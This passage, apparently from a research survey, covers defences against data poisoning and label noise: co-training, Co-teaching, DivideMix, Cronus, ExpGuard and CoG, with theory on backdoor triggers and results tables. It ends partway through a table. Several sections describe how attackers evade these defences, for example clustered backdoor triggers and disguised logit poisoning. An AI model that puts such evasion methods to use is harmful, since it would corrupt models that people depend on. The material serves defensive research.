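Noise chosen by an adversary is much more damaging. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* presents Kearns and Li's theorem that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε if an adversary controls a share ε/(1 + ε) or more of the examples. For a target error of 10%, the limit is 9.1%. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) notes that this kind of noise roughly corresponds to an attack that adds examples to a training set. The limit is for the worst case, but well-chosen poison can do more damage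 than its share suggests. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), 3% of poisoned data raised a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23%.

The theory also needs both models to be right more than half the time, and they can meet this condition on average while being wrong on nearly all inputs of one kind. Suppose, as in the earlier backdoor example, that 100 of 10,000 inputs contain a trigger and each model independently follows it 95% of the time. On the other inputs, the models now make independent errors only 10% of the time. Over the whole pool, each model has an error of 10.9% and they disagree on 17.9% of inputs, which is above the threshold of 16.3%. On the triggered inputs alone, they disagree only 9.5% of the time, while the threshold would be 142.5%, which no pair of models can reach.

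The affected inputs need not contain a trigger. Jagielski and Severi (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, concentrated errors on one natural group of inputs and proved that under some assumptions no defence against such an attack is possible. For attacks on a single chosen input, *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to the attacker's share of the data multiplied by the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are. This result assumes that some available classifier would be perfect without the attack. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) drops that assumption and proves that, for learners that use randomness, the extra error is proportional to the square root of that product. The square root of a small number is larger than the number, so a small attack can add more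 error in this case.

Low disagreement does not prove low error on such inputs. Jiang and colleagues showed that disagreement equals error, on average, when an ensemble is well calibrated, meaning roughly that an answer given by 70% of its networks is right 70% of the time. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement rises, and that a developer needs labels to check calibration on new data. Backdoored models can be badly calibrated even when they rarely disagree. In the example above, they disagree on 9.5% of triggered inputs and are wrong on 95%.

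A backdoor can make selection by confidence worse than random selection, which the 2017 article treats as the worst case because a developer with unreliable confidence scores can always fall back on it. If a pool of 10,000 inputs contains 100 with the trigger, a random batch of 500 would include about five of them. If the models are most confident on triggered inputs, the 500 most confident choices would include all 100.

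### How a student can correct its teacher

Wang and Zhou's analysis shows when a wrong classifier fits the training labels worse than a correct one, but it treats the inputs as unrelated. Later theory considers a student model that learns from pseudo-labels, which are labels supplied by a teacher model, and explains how similar inputs can help the student reject wrong labels.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, studied a student model trained to match a teacher's pseudo-labels and to give the same answer for slightly altered versions of an input. Two inputs are neighbours if some altered version of one is also an altered version of the other. Their expansion condition requires every small set of inputs from a class to have a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set. It is related to the condition Balcan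 and colleagues used for co-training, but it allows for wrong pseudo-labels.

Suppose the student copies a set V of the teacher's mistakes. To stay consistent, it must give the same wrong answer to the neighbours of V. If V is large enough, its neighbours with correct pseudo-labels outnumber V. The student would then contradict more correct pseudo-labels than it matches wrong ones, so the best-fitting student does not copy V.

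For the proof, the teacher must be wrong on less than a third of each class, and c must be above 3. The student's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) × (teacher's error) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where μ is the share of inputs so close to another class that a small alteration could cross the boundary. If μ is negligible, c is 6 and the teacher is wrong on 10% of each class, the student's error is at most 4%.

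Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a different bound and tried to measure expansion on real data. Let α be the share of wrong pseudo-labels in a class, and m the share of pseudo-labels that the student contradicts. Their c measures how well correct labels reach the mistakes: any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the error is at most

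m + α(1 − 3c/2)

When α and m are both 10%, setting c to 0.8 gives a bound of 8%, so the student must be better than its teacher. If c is zero, the bound is 20%, which holds for any student without a theory of expansion.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise left the review unlabelled. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's numerical summary of each review. Paraphrases of a review counted as its neighbours.

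| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected the teacher on negative reviews but not on positive ones, in line with the bounds. The experiment was small, and Lang and colleagues could search only approximately for the set of examples with the worst expansion. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) applies the theory to images of brain cells, where the error bound was 32% and the observed error was 17%.

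The kind of student also matters. Lang and colleagues point out that a student given only word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the rule exactly, including its mistakes.

Another line of theory measures the student's gain by how much it disagrees with its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves this relationship for models that predict numbers and suggests that a similar one should hold for classifiers. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theory to other measures of error and notes that it resembles co-training, where the useful information also comes from disagreement.

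### A tight cluster of poisoned points

Suppose 10% of the images in one class contain a trigger, and the teacher gives all of them the attacker's label. If the allowed alterations are small changes in brightness or position, every neighbour of a triggered image also contains the trigger and has the same wrong label, so c is zero. A student that copies every pseudo-label gives neighbours the same label and is wrong on every triggered image. Its error is 10%, which equals Lang and colleagues' bound.

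Wang and Zhou reach a comparable result by treating co-training as the spread of labels through a graph of similar examples. Co-training labels every example correctly only if labels can reach all of them and the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones at each one. A cluster connected only to poisoned examples does not meet these conditions in either model.

Better-connected poison can also survive if there is little of it. Wei and colleagues' proof rules out copying only for sets of mistakes larger than the teacher's error divided by c − 1. With a teacher error of 10% and c = 6, the threshold is 2% of inputs, so a backdoor that affects 1% could persist in full without violating the theorem.

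The developer can try to connect the cluster of triggered images to clean data by choosing stronger alterations. Cropping the corners of an image, for example, would remove a black square there and give the triggered image clean neighbours with correct labels. An attacker who expects cropping can spread the trigger across the whole image instead. The developer can also have the teacher label only inputs without triggers, so that its pseudo-labels reveal little of the backdoor to a new student. *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023) studies self-training from a teacher with an attack success rate of 100% and argues that well-designed self-training can lead a student to rely on sounder features than the trigger.

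There is evidence that common backdoors form isolated groups. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, found that training on poisoned examples did not improve accuracy on clean ones, or vice versa. To separate the two, their algorithm repeatedly trains on part of the data and keeps the examples that the model fits best, until it has a group that generalises mainly to itself. Models trained on the different groups then vote on which groups are clean, with larger groups counting for more. The attack success rate fell below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Isolation keeps correct labels from reaching a backdoor, but it can also make the backdoor easier to find if most examples are clean.

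## Pairs of networks that screen out wrong labels, 2017–2020

Co-training starts with a few trusted labels and a large pool of unlabelled examples. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers used pairs of neural networks for a different problem, in which every example has a label but some labels are wrong and nobody knows which. This is closer to the problem a developer with poisoned data faces, although the wrong labels in these studies came from automatic labelling or a random number generator, not from an attacker.

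### Patterns first, exceptions later

A large network can memorise its whole training set, wrong labels included, but this takes time. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network fitted its training labels well, then fell as the network memorised the random labels.

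The likely reason is that correct labels follow patterns. What a network learns from one correctly labelled cat helps it classify thousands of others. Learning a random wrong label doesn't help with other images, so the network has to learn each wrong label separately. Arpit and colleagues also trained networks from 100 random starting points for a single pass over the data. With real data, many images were classified correctly by nearly all the networks or by almost none, which suggests that some images fit a common pattern and others don't. With random data, the images differed much less in difficulty.

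A model's loss on an example measures how badly it fits the given label. The usual formula is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label, so the loss is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 4.6 when p is 1%. Early in training, a small loss suggests that the label is correct. Small-loss selection therefore means training only on examples with small losses. It has to begin before the network memorises the wrong labels, because memorised labels also have small losses.

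A single network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes, as in self-training. A second network that makes different mistakes might not repeat those of the first.

### Training only on disagreements

When a classifier is already accurate, most of the labels it contradicts are wrong. Suppose a yes/no classifier is right 95% of the time, and random flips have corrupted 20% of the training labels. It correctly contradicts 19% of the labels and wrongly contradicts another 4%. A learning rule that updates the classifier only on contradicted labels would therefore make 83% of its updates on wrong labels.

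Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, proposed training two networks and updating them only on examples where their predictions differ. An example's label doesn't affect whether it is selected, so if the noise is random, 20% of the updates in this scenario use wrong labels, however accurate the networks become.

They proved that the method finishes quickly for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, if some linear rule would classify the clean data perfectly. The expected number of updates is at most

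3(4K + 1)‖w\*‖² / (1 − 2μ)²

where μ is the share of flipped labels, w\* the weights of a perfect classifier and K the length of the longer starting weight vector. The noise term is the same as in the result behind tri-training's acceptance test. If 40% of labels are wrong, the bound is 25 times as high as for clean labels.

The trained classifiers may still be inaccurate. If they start out identical, they never disagree and so never learn. Even with random starting weights and no noise, there are datasets on which the final error rate is very likely to be at least one in eight. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz therefore advise training both networks in the ordinary way first, then updating them only on examples where they disagree. They tested Decoupling on photographs of faces, with gender labels that an online service guessed from each person's name, and it did better than comparable methods.

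### Exchanging small-loss examples

Decoupling limits the influence of wrong labels but does not remove them. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) found that the examples Decoupling trained on were no more likely to have correct labels than the data as a whole. Their method trains two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights.

1. Draw a batch of 128 examples with their given labels.
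2. Compute each network's loss on every example in the batch.
3. For each network, select the share R(T) of the batch with the smallest losses.
4. Train the first network on the second one's selection, and the second on the first one's.

The share to keep depends on T, the number of passes through the data so far:

R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the estimated share of wrong labels. If τ is 45%, each network selects about 99 of the 128 examples after five passes and about 70 from the tenth pass onwards. The share starts high because the networks have not yet begun to memorise wrong labels, and it falls before they do.

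In Co-teaching, the networks exchange only their selections of training examples. Every example keeps its given label, so the method can leave out a wrong label but cannot correct it. Each network trains on the examples its peer selected, so a network's bad choice affects the peer first, and the peer may not repeat it.

Han and colleagues added two kinds of noise to clean datasets. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over all the other classes. Pair flipping gives every mislabelled example in a class the same wrong label, as when annotators confuse two similar animals. The table gives test accuracy averaged over the last ten training passes. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten. The version of MentorNet tested here is a single network that selects its own small-loss examples.

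| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Decoupling | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 76.3% | 80.4% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 48.9% | 51.5% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| CIFAR-10, pair 45% | 49.5% | 48.8% | 58.1% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 47.6% | 44.5% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 25.2% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, pair 45% | 32.0% | 26.1% | 31.6% | 34.8% |

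Compared with MentorNet, Co-teaching's second network raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points under 50% symmetric noise and by more than 14 under pair flipping. At 20% symmetric noise, a method that estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class did better than Co-teaching, with 84.6% on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell to 6.6% under pair flipping.

Co-teaching also requires a rough estimate of the fraction of wrong labels, and these tests used the true fraction. On MNIST with 45% pair flipping, accuracy was 87.6% when each network eventually dropped 45% of every batch, 97.9% when it dropped 56%, and 69.5% when it dropped 68%. A developer who suspects poisoning rarely has such an estimate.

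### Agreement or disagreement

The two networks in Co-teaching gradually become alike, as Wang and Zhou's theory predicts for co-training. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2019) argues that once that happens, Co-teaching works no better than MentorNet. Its method, Co-teaching+, first discards every example on which the networks agree, and the networks then exchange small-loss examples from the rest. This keeps the networks different but uses little data. If they disagree on 15% of a batch of 128 examples and keep half of those, each network trains on about ten.

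On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Co-teaching+ was more accurate than Co-teaching under symmetric noise, at 47.7% against 45.6% with 20% noise and 41.2% against 37.1% with 50% noise. Under 45% pair flipping it was slightly less accurate, at 26.5% against 27.4%. When Yu and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with images from other datasets but kept the labels, the two methods differed by no more than half a percentage point.

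Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Combating Noisy Labels by Agreement*, took the opposite approach. Their method, JoCoR, gives the two networks a joint loss on each example:

(1 − λ)(loss of network 1 + loss of network 2) + λ(difference between their predictions)

JoCoR treats the examples with the smallest joint loss as clean and trains both networks on them. The joint loss is small when both networks fit the label and their predictions are close together. The weight λ sets how much the closeness of the predictions matters. Like co-training, JoCoR relies on different models being unlikely to agree on a wrong label.

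The comparison of the methods used a seven-layer network. With asymmetric noise, only half of the classes contain some wrong labels, and the mislabelled examples are given the label of a similar class.

| Data and noise | Co-teaching | Co-teaching+ | JoCoR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 71.3% | 57.1% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 26.6% | 24.2% | 27.8% |
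| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 43.7% | 49.3% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 35.0% | 40.0% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 15.2% | 13.4% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 28.4% | 33.6% | 32.7% |

JoCoR did best in seven of the eight comparisons, helped somewhat by a clean validation set used to choose λ. Without the agreement term, its accuracy was about the same as Co-teaching's and declined similarly late in training. Adding the term nearly eliminated this decline on MNIST. Agreement seems to reduce memorisation, perhaps because a network that memorises a random label starts to disagree with a peer that has not.

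On Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with real labelling errors, JoCoR reached a final accuracy of 69.8% and Co-teaching reached 68.5%. Co-teaching+ reached 58.8%, which was worse than ordinary training (64.7%).

Other comparisons of Co-teaching and Co-teaching+ gave mixed results. In *Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021), Co-teaching had the lower error in 21 of 27 comparisons, and Co-teaching+ did better only under heavier pair flipping or mixed noise. In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021), Co-teaching+ did better in 12 of 13 settings on one dataset and worse in all eight on another. The ranking also depends heavily on the network. Yu and colleagues found Co-teaching+ better than Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 with a small network, while Wei, Feng and colleagues found it mostly worse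 with a larger one.

Selecting data by disagreement looks unreliable because it discards so many correctly labelled examples. Keeping the networks different may still help. In *Ensemble Co-Teaching for Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks under Label Noise*, Miyaji and Corrêa did this by adding small random changes to one network's weights, and trained both networks on any example that either selected. On MNIST with 45% pair flipping, their method reached 91.0% accuracy, compared with 88.9% for Co-teaching and 86.5% for Co-teaching+. The test was small, and the method also changed the selection rule, so the added difference between the networks may not account for all of the gain.

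### Replacing suspect labels

All these methods waste the images whose labels they reject. Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, kept the images and replaced the labels.

1. Train both networks on all the data for a few passes.
2. Fit two bell curves to each network's losses, one for small losses and one for large. The probability w that an example belongs to the small-loss curve serves as the probability that its label is correct.
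3. Keep the label if w is at least 0.5, and otherwise treat the example as unlabelled. Each network trains on the division that the other one's losses produced.
4. For a labelled example, blend the given label y with the prediction p of the network in training: wy + (1 − w)p.
5. For an unlabelled example, average the two networks' predictions to get a pseudo-label.
6. Make these labels more confident, blend pairs of examples by mixup, and train.

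DivideMix is closer to the original co-training than Co-teaching is, because its networks supply labels as well as select examples. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 over the last ten passes. To find out what the second network contributed, Li, Socher and Hoi also trained one network alone, and tested one network from a jointly trained pair.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Co-teaching+ | DivideMix, one network trained alone | DivideMix, one network from the pair | DivideMix, both networks |
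|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 82.7% | 88.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Symmetric 50% | 57.9% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
| Symmetric 80% | 26.1% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Symmetric 90% | 16.8% | 30.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% | 75.4% |
| Asymmetric 40% | 72.3% | not reported | 90.6% | 91.4% | 92.1% |

These percentages are not directly comparable with those in the earlier tables. The network is larger, and the random replacement sometimes picks the correct label, so "50%" noise leaves about 45% of labels wrong.

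A single network that relabelled its own suspect examples achieved most of the large improvement over Co-teaching+. Training with a peer added between 0.2 and 1.0 percentage points, and averaging the two networks' predictions at test time added another 0.5 to 1.2.

When the noise was asymmetric, meaning that the wrong labels followed a pattern such as deer labelled as horses, the network fitted them during the first few passes. Most losses were then close to zero, so the two curves could no longer separate correct labels from wrong ones, a problem that random noise did not cause. Li, Socher and Hoi reduced the problem by penalising confident predictions during those passes.

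### Where the methods stand now

Researchers still compare new methods with Co-teaching and DivideMix, and *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that several later methods also treat suspect examples as unlabelled. Some newer work doesn't select examples at all. For instance, *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two classifiers on a language model's pseudo-labels, keeps every label, and weights each one by how training on it has gone so far.

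The methods do less well on realistic errors than on random ones. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods, including Co-teaching, Co-teaching+ and DivideMix, on seven medical image datasets. Performance fell substantially when the label noise was heavy or came from real clinical labelling. Uneven class sizes also affected the methods that select examples, probably because a network learns rare diseases slowly and so has large losses on their correct labels. Ma and colleagues got better results with a separate selection threshold for each class.

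*When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024) examined images that can have several labels, including pictures of sewer defects. Dropping more examples helped Co-teaching when the errors were simple and random, but small-loss selection failed when they were more complex. A model trained only on the correctly labelled images showed that accurate selection would have helped. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that Co-teaching and DivideMix both depend on wrong labels being harder to fit than correct ones.

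### Labels chosen by an attacker

An attacker who knows that a defence trusts small losses can look for wrong labels that are easy to fit. *BadLabel* (2023) presents a label-flipping attack that is much harder for these methods than ordinary noise. It reports that existing methods do very well on ordinary noise, but describes their performance under harder noise as an open problem. Robust DivideMix, a modified version of DivideMix, improved accuracy under the attack and roughly matched the original on other noise. The paper calls it only a first attempt.

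In the random-noise experiments, the correct label was still the most common one among similar images. Even with 45% pair flipping, 55% of cat images keep the label "cat". Han and colleagues note that above 50% pair flipping, the true labels can't be learned without further assumptions. A backdoor can exceed that limit within a small group of images, because every image with the trigger may have the attacker's label, even if these images make up only 1% of the data.

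A trigger is a simple pattern, and later experiments found that networks often learn it early. The poisoned examples then have small losses in both networks, so Co-teaching tends to keep them. If it drops 20% of 50,000 images but none of the 500 with the trigger, the poisoned share rises from 1% to 1.25%. JoCoR keeps these examples too, since the networks agree on them. Co-teaching+ would stop training on them only after both networks had learned the trigger.

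DivideMix can relabel examples but has the same weakness. When w is at least 0.5, it blends the given label with the networks' predictions and gives that label at least half the weight. If a poisoned example has a small loss, its label may become less certain, but the predictions cannot outweigh it.

Exchanging selections could help some clean-label attacks. In the attack by Shafahi and colleagues, the poison is an image of a dog whose internal representation in the target network resembles that of a particular fish image. The target network would probably have a large loss on the label "dog" and leave the image out of its selection. But a peer with different internal representations may have a small loss on it, as it would on an ordinary image of a dog. The peer would then select the image for training the target network.

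## The first defences against deliberate poisoning, 2019–2021

The noisy-label methods trained both networks on the same examples, so a poisoned pattern could mislead both in the same way. Two early defences against deliberate attackers were designed to make the models less likely to share errors. In Cronus (2019), each model trains on a different owner's data. In CoG (2021), the models share a dataset, but each relies mainly on a different kind of information in it.

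### Sharing predictions instead of weights

Cronus is a form of federated learning, in which several parties, such as hospitals, train models together without sharing their data. In standard federated learning, each party trains a copy of the same model and sends its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) to a central server. The server averages the weights and sends the result back. A single malicious party that knows the other parties' weights can choose its own to make the average produce any model it wants.

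In *Cronus*, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019) had the parties share predictions instead. This requires a public dataset to serve as the unlabelled pool.

1. Each party trains its own model on its private data.
2. The party uses its model to predict the probability of every class for each public example, and sends these predictions to the server.
3. For each example, the server discards outlying predictions and averages the rest.
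4. Each party trains on its private data and on the public examples, using the server's averages as pseudo-labels.
5. The parties repeat the process from step 2.

The parties can use different kinds of model, as long as the models predict the same classes. The threat is broader than poisoned data, because malicious parties can send any predictions they like. It also includes the case where somebody else has poisoned an honest party's data.

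### How the server filters predictions

Suppose 11 honest parties give an image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog, while 9 malicious parties give "dog" 100%. A plain average gives "dog" 50.5%, so the malicious parties decide the label.

The filter finds the direction in which the predictions vary most, which here runs from "cat" to "dog". It then removes the predictions farthest from the average in that direction. The malicious predictions are farther away because they are the smaller group. Removing a quarter of the 20 predictions leaves 11 honest and four malicious ones and raises the average for "cat" to 66%. Removing five more eliminates the last four malicious predictions and one honest one.

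Attackers can try to be less conspicuous by making smaller changes. But to shift the average, they all have to push in the same direction, which increases the variation in that direction. Chang and colleagues rely on a theorem about this kind of filter. With enough parties, there is a 90% chance that the filtered average is within a distance proportional to σ√ε of the honest average, where ε is the share of malicious parties and σ measures how much honest predictions vary. The number of parties needed is proportional to

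(d/ε) log d

where d is how many numbers each party sends for one average. For predictions, d is the number of classes, often ten. For weights, it can be in the millions. By this formula, filtering weights to the same standard would take between 120,000 and about a million times as many parties.

Other filters for weights need fewer parties, but their possible error grows with the square root of the number of weights. If honest models differ by about 0.01 in each weight, an attacker can shift each of a million weights by 0.01 without standing out, which moves the model a distance of 10 (0.01 × √1,000,000). The same shift in each of ten predicted probabilities moves the prediction by only about 0.03. Honest models also agree more closely on predictions than on weights, which makes malicious predictions easier to spot.

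In the experiments, the server used a simpler filter that twice removed a fixed share of the predictions. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (Roux, Zimmer and Pokutta, 2024) describes this filter as a heuristic and notes that the original filter's statistical assumptions do not hold for shared predictions.

### Accuracy with and without malicious parties

Chang and colleagues tested Cronus on MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and shopping records (Purchase). They compared it with averaging weights and with several filters for weights, including Bulyan. They tested each method against almost as many malicious parties as it was supposed to tolerate. For Cronus, this was 15 of 31 parties on CIFAR-10 and Purchase, 27 of 55 on MNIST and 31 of 63 on SVHN. For Bulyan, it was between four of 20 and nine of 41. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging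 attack on each method.

| Dataset | Own data only | Averaged weights, no attack | Cronus, no attack | Bulyan, attacked | Cronus, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 87.5% | 95.9% | 91.1% | 15.5% | 89.8% |
| MNIST | 92.8% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Purchase | 76.3% | 93.3% | 89.6% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.8% | 88.4% | 80.1% | 75.6% | 78.0% |

Attacks lowered Cronus's accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, whereas a single malicious party reduced the accuracy of plain weight averaging to 11.3% or less on every dataset. Honest parties using Cronus still did better under attack than they would have alone. But when nobody attacked, Cronus was less accurate than weight averaging, by 8.3 points on CIFAR-10.

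All of these attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors. The attacks were also poorly suited to testing the defence. Yu, Zhu and Hu (2024), in *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures*, object that researchers had tested Cronus and similar systems with older attacks that ignored how knowledge passes between models through their predictions.

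### Attacks designed for shared predictions

Roux and colleagues agree that sharing predictions limits what an attacker can do, because two sets of class probabilities can be at most √2 apart, while two sets of weights can be any distance apart. In their system, a server trains its own model on the parties' predictions. When nine of 20 parties agreed on a random label for each image, accuracy on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, fell only from 80.2% to 76.9%, even with a plain average of the predictions.

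They then designed two stronger attacks, in which the malicious parties see the honest predictions before sending their own. In the first, the malicious parties put all their probability on the class that the honest parties consider least likely. In the second, they put it on the class least similar to the honest answer, such as "dog" for a ship. Roux and colleagues consider the second attack unrealistic because it uses a pretrained model to measure similarity, so its results are a rough estimate of the most damage such an attack could do.

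The table shows accuracy when nine of the 20 parties are malicious. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the predictions.

| Data and attack | Plain average | Cronus filter | Geometric median | ExpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10, random label | 76.9% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 78.8% |
| CINIC-10, least likely class | 54.6% | 71.1% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| CINIC-10, least similar class | 45.9% | 65.9% | 71.2% | 79.2% |
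| CIFAR-10, random label | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, least likely class | 73.4% | 80.6% | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10, least similar class | 68.4% | 74.5% | 78.4% | 85.5% |

Without an attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%. With the Cronus filter, accuracy fell by as much as 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CINIC-10, far more than in the original tests. This test used the filter inside a different system, so the full Cronus procedure might do somewhat better or worse.

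The Cronus filter checks each example separately and keeps no record of the result. ExpGuard, the defence that Roux and colleagues propose, keeps a record of each party. In each round, it measures how far a party's predictions deviate across the whole public dataset, then multiplies the party's weight in the average by e^(−deviation), so a party that keeps making unusual predictions soon loses its influence.

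Malicious parties can get past ExpGuard if, instead of giving strange answers, they copy whichever honest prediction would do the most damage for each example. Suppose nine of the 11 honest parties correctly label an image "cat" and two mistake it for a dog. If all nine malicious parties copy the mistake, "dog" wins by 11 to nine, and a filter that removes the smaller group discards the correct answers. For the similarity attack, copying reduced ExpGuard's accuracy from 79.2% to 72.9% on CINIC-10 and from 62.1% to 46.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.8% on CIFAR-100 when every party was honest. Plain averaging was slightly more accurate than ExpGuard against these disguised attacks, but far less accurate against the obvious ones.

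An attacker can do something similar without seeing anyone else's predictions. In *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), each malicious party reports its own model's second choice with high confidence. If the model ranks "cat" first and "deer" second for an image, the party reports "deer". The second choice is often a mistake that an honest party's model might make too. The malicious party keeps training its own model on correct labels, so the model's second choices remain plausible wrong answers.

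Researchers are still looking for ways to use predictions to identify malicious parties. In *LiBRA*, Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026) have parties share weights, but use a summary of each model's outputs to decide whose weights to trust. For a ten-class task, the summary is 100 numbers, while a model has up to 4.9 million weights. Comparing summaries worked about as well as comparing weights, but each party computes its own summary, so a malicious party could forge its own. Tijani and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

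### When separate parties share an error

Cronus depends on the honest parties having collected their data separately. If an attacker poisons a website and 11 of 20 parties copy their training data from it, all 11 may learn the same wrong answer. The filter will then treat the nine correct parties as outliers, even though nobody deliberately sent false predictions. The limit on malicious parties therefore has to include every honest party the poison reaches. A developer with only one dataset can divide it among several models. Later methods do this, which makes it possible to prove how many poisoned examples they can tolerate.

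Separate data also helps little if one model labels all of it. In *Poisoning Semi-supervised Federated Learning via Unlabeled Data*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2020) studied a system in which only the server had labelled examples. The server trained a model on them and sent it to the parties, who used it to label their own data and had no other source of labels to check against. By manipulating 0.1% of the unlabelled examples, an attacker could get a chosen target assigned to any class.

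In Cronus, the pseudo-labels come from many models, but every party trains on the same averages. A wrong label that survives the filter therefore reaches all the parties, which makes them more likely to agree on it in the next round.

### Links and features as two views

In *CoG*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) returned to data similar to Blum and Mitchell's web pages. They worked with graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links. In their three datasets, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, the nodes are documents and the links are citations. The task is to predict each document's subject from its citations and its features, such as the words it contains.

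A standard graph convolutional network (GCN) classifies a document partly by using the features of the documents it is linked to, so false links can mislead it. If an attacker links a genetics paper to several database papers, the network may assign the genetics paper to the wrong subject. CoG pairs a GCN with an ordinary neural network that uses only each document's own features.

1. Train both models on the labelled nodes, which make up 10% of the total.
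2. Let each model label the 250 unlabelled nodes on which it is most confident.
3. If both models choose the same node, keep the more confident model's label.
4. Add the new labels to the training set of both models and repeat.
5. For the final answer, average the two models' probabilities.

Different kinds of model may give different probabilities for the same degree of certainty. Wu and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling to adjust each model's probabilities to match how often it is right on a separate validation set. This raised accuracy by one to two percentage points. They also keep the proportions of the classes fixed. If 30% of the original labels are for one subject, 75 of each model's 250 new labels must be for that subject. Without this rule, the most common subject gradually came to dominate the labels and accuracy fell.

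The feature model doesn't use the links, so changing them can't directly alter its predictions, and an attack that fools the GCN transfers poorly to it. Two models that both use the links offer much less protection. When Wu and colleagues combined a GCN with a different type of graph network, an attack on the links transferred well between them, and the pair was not much more robust than one model.

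The attack can still reach the feature model through the GCN's pseudo-labels, but in CoG the feature model can also correct the GCN. An earlier defence, UM-GNN, had the same weakness without this correction, because only its feature model learned from the other model. UM-GNN did slightly better than CoG when the attacker changed few links, but much worse when the attacker changed more and the graph network's labels became unreliable.

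### Accuracy with altered links

The main experiments used Metattack, a poisoning attack that looks for the link changes that will do the most damage after training. The attack budget is the number of changes as a share of all links. The table compares CoG with an undefended GCN and Pro-GNN, the strongest of the earlier defences tested, which tries to reconstruct a clean graph during training.

| Dataset and method | No attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
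|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 83.5% | 76.6% | 70.4% | 65.1% | 59.6% |
| Cora, Pro-GNN | 83.0% | 82.3% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 73.3% |
| Cora, CoG | 84.1% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 76.7% |
| Citeseer, GCN | 72.0% | 70.9% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 62.0% |
| Citeseer, Pro-GNN | 73.3% | 72.9% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
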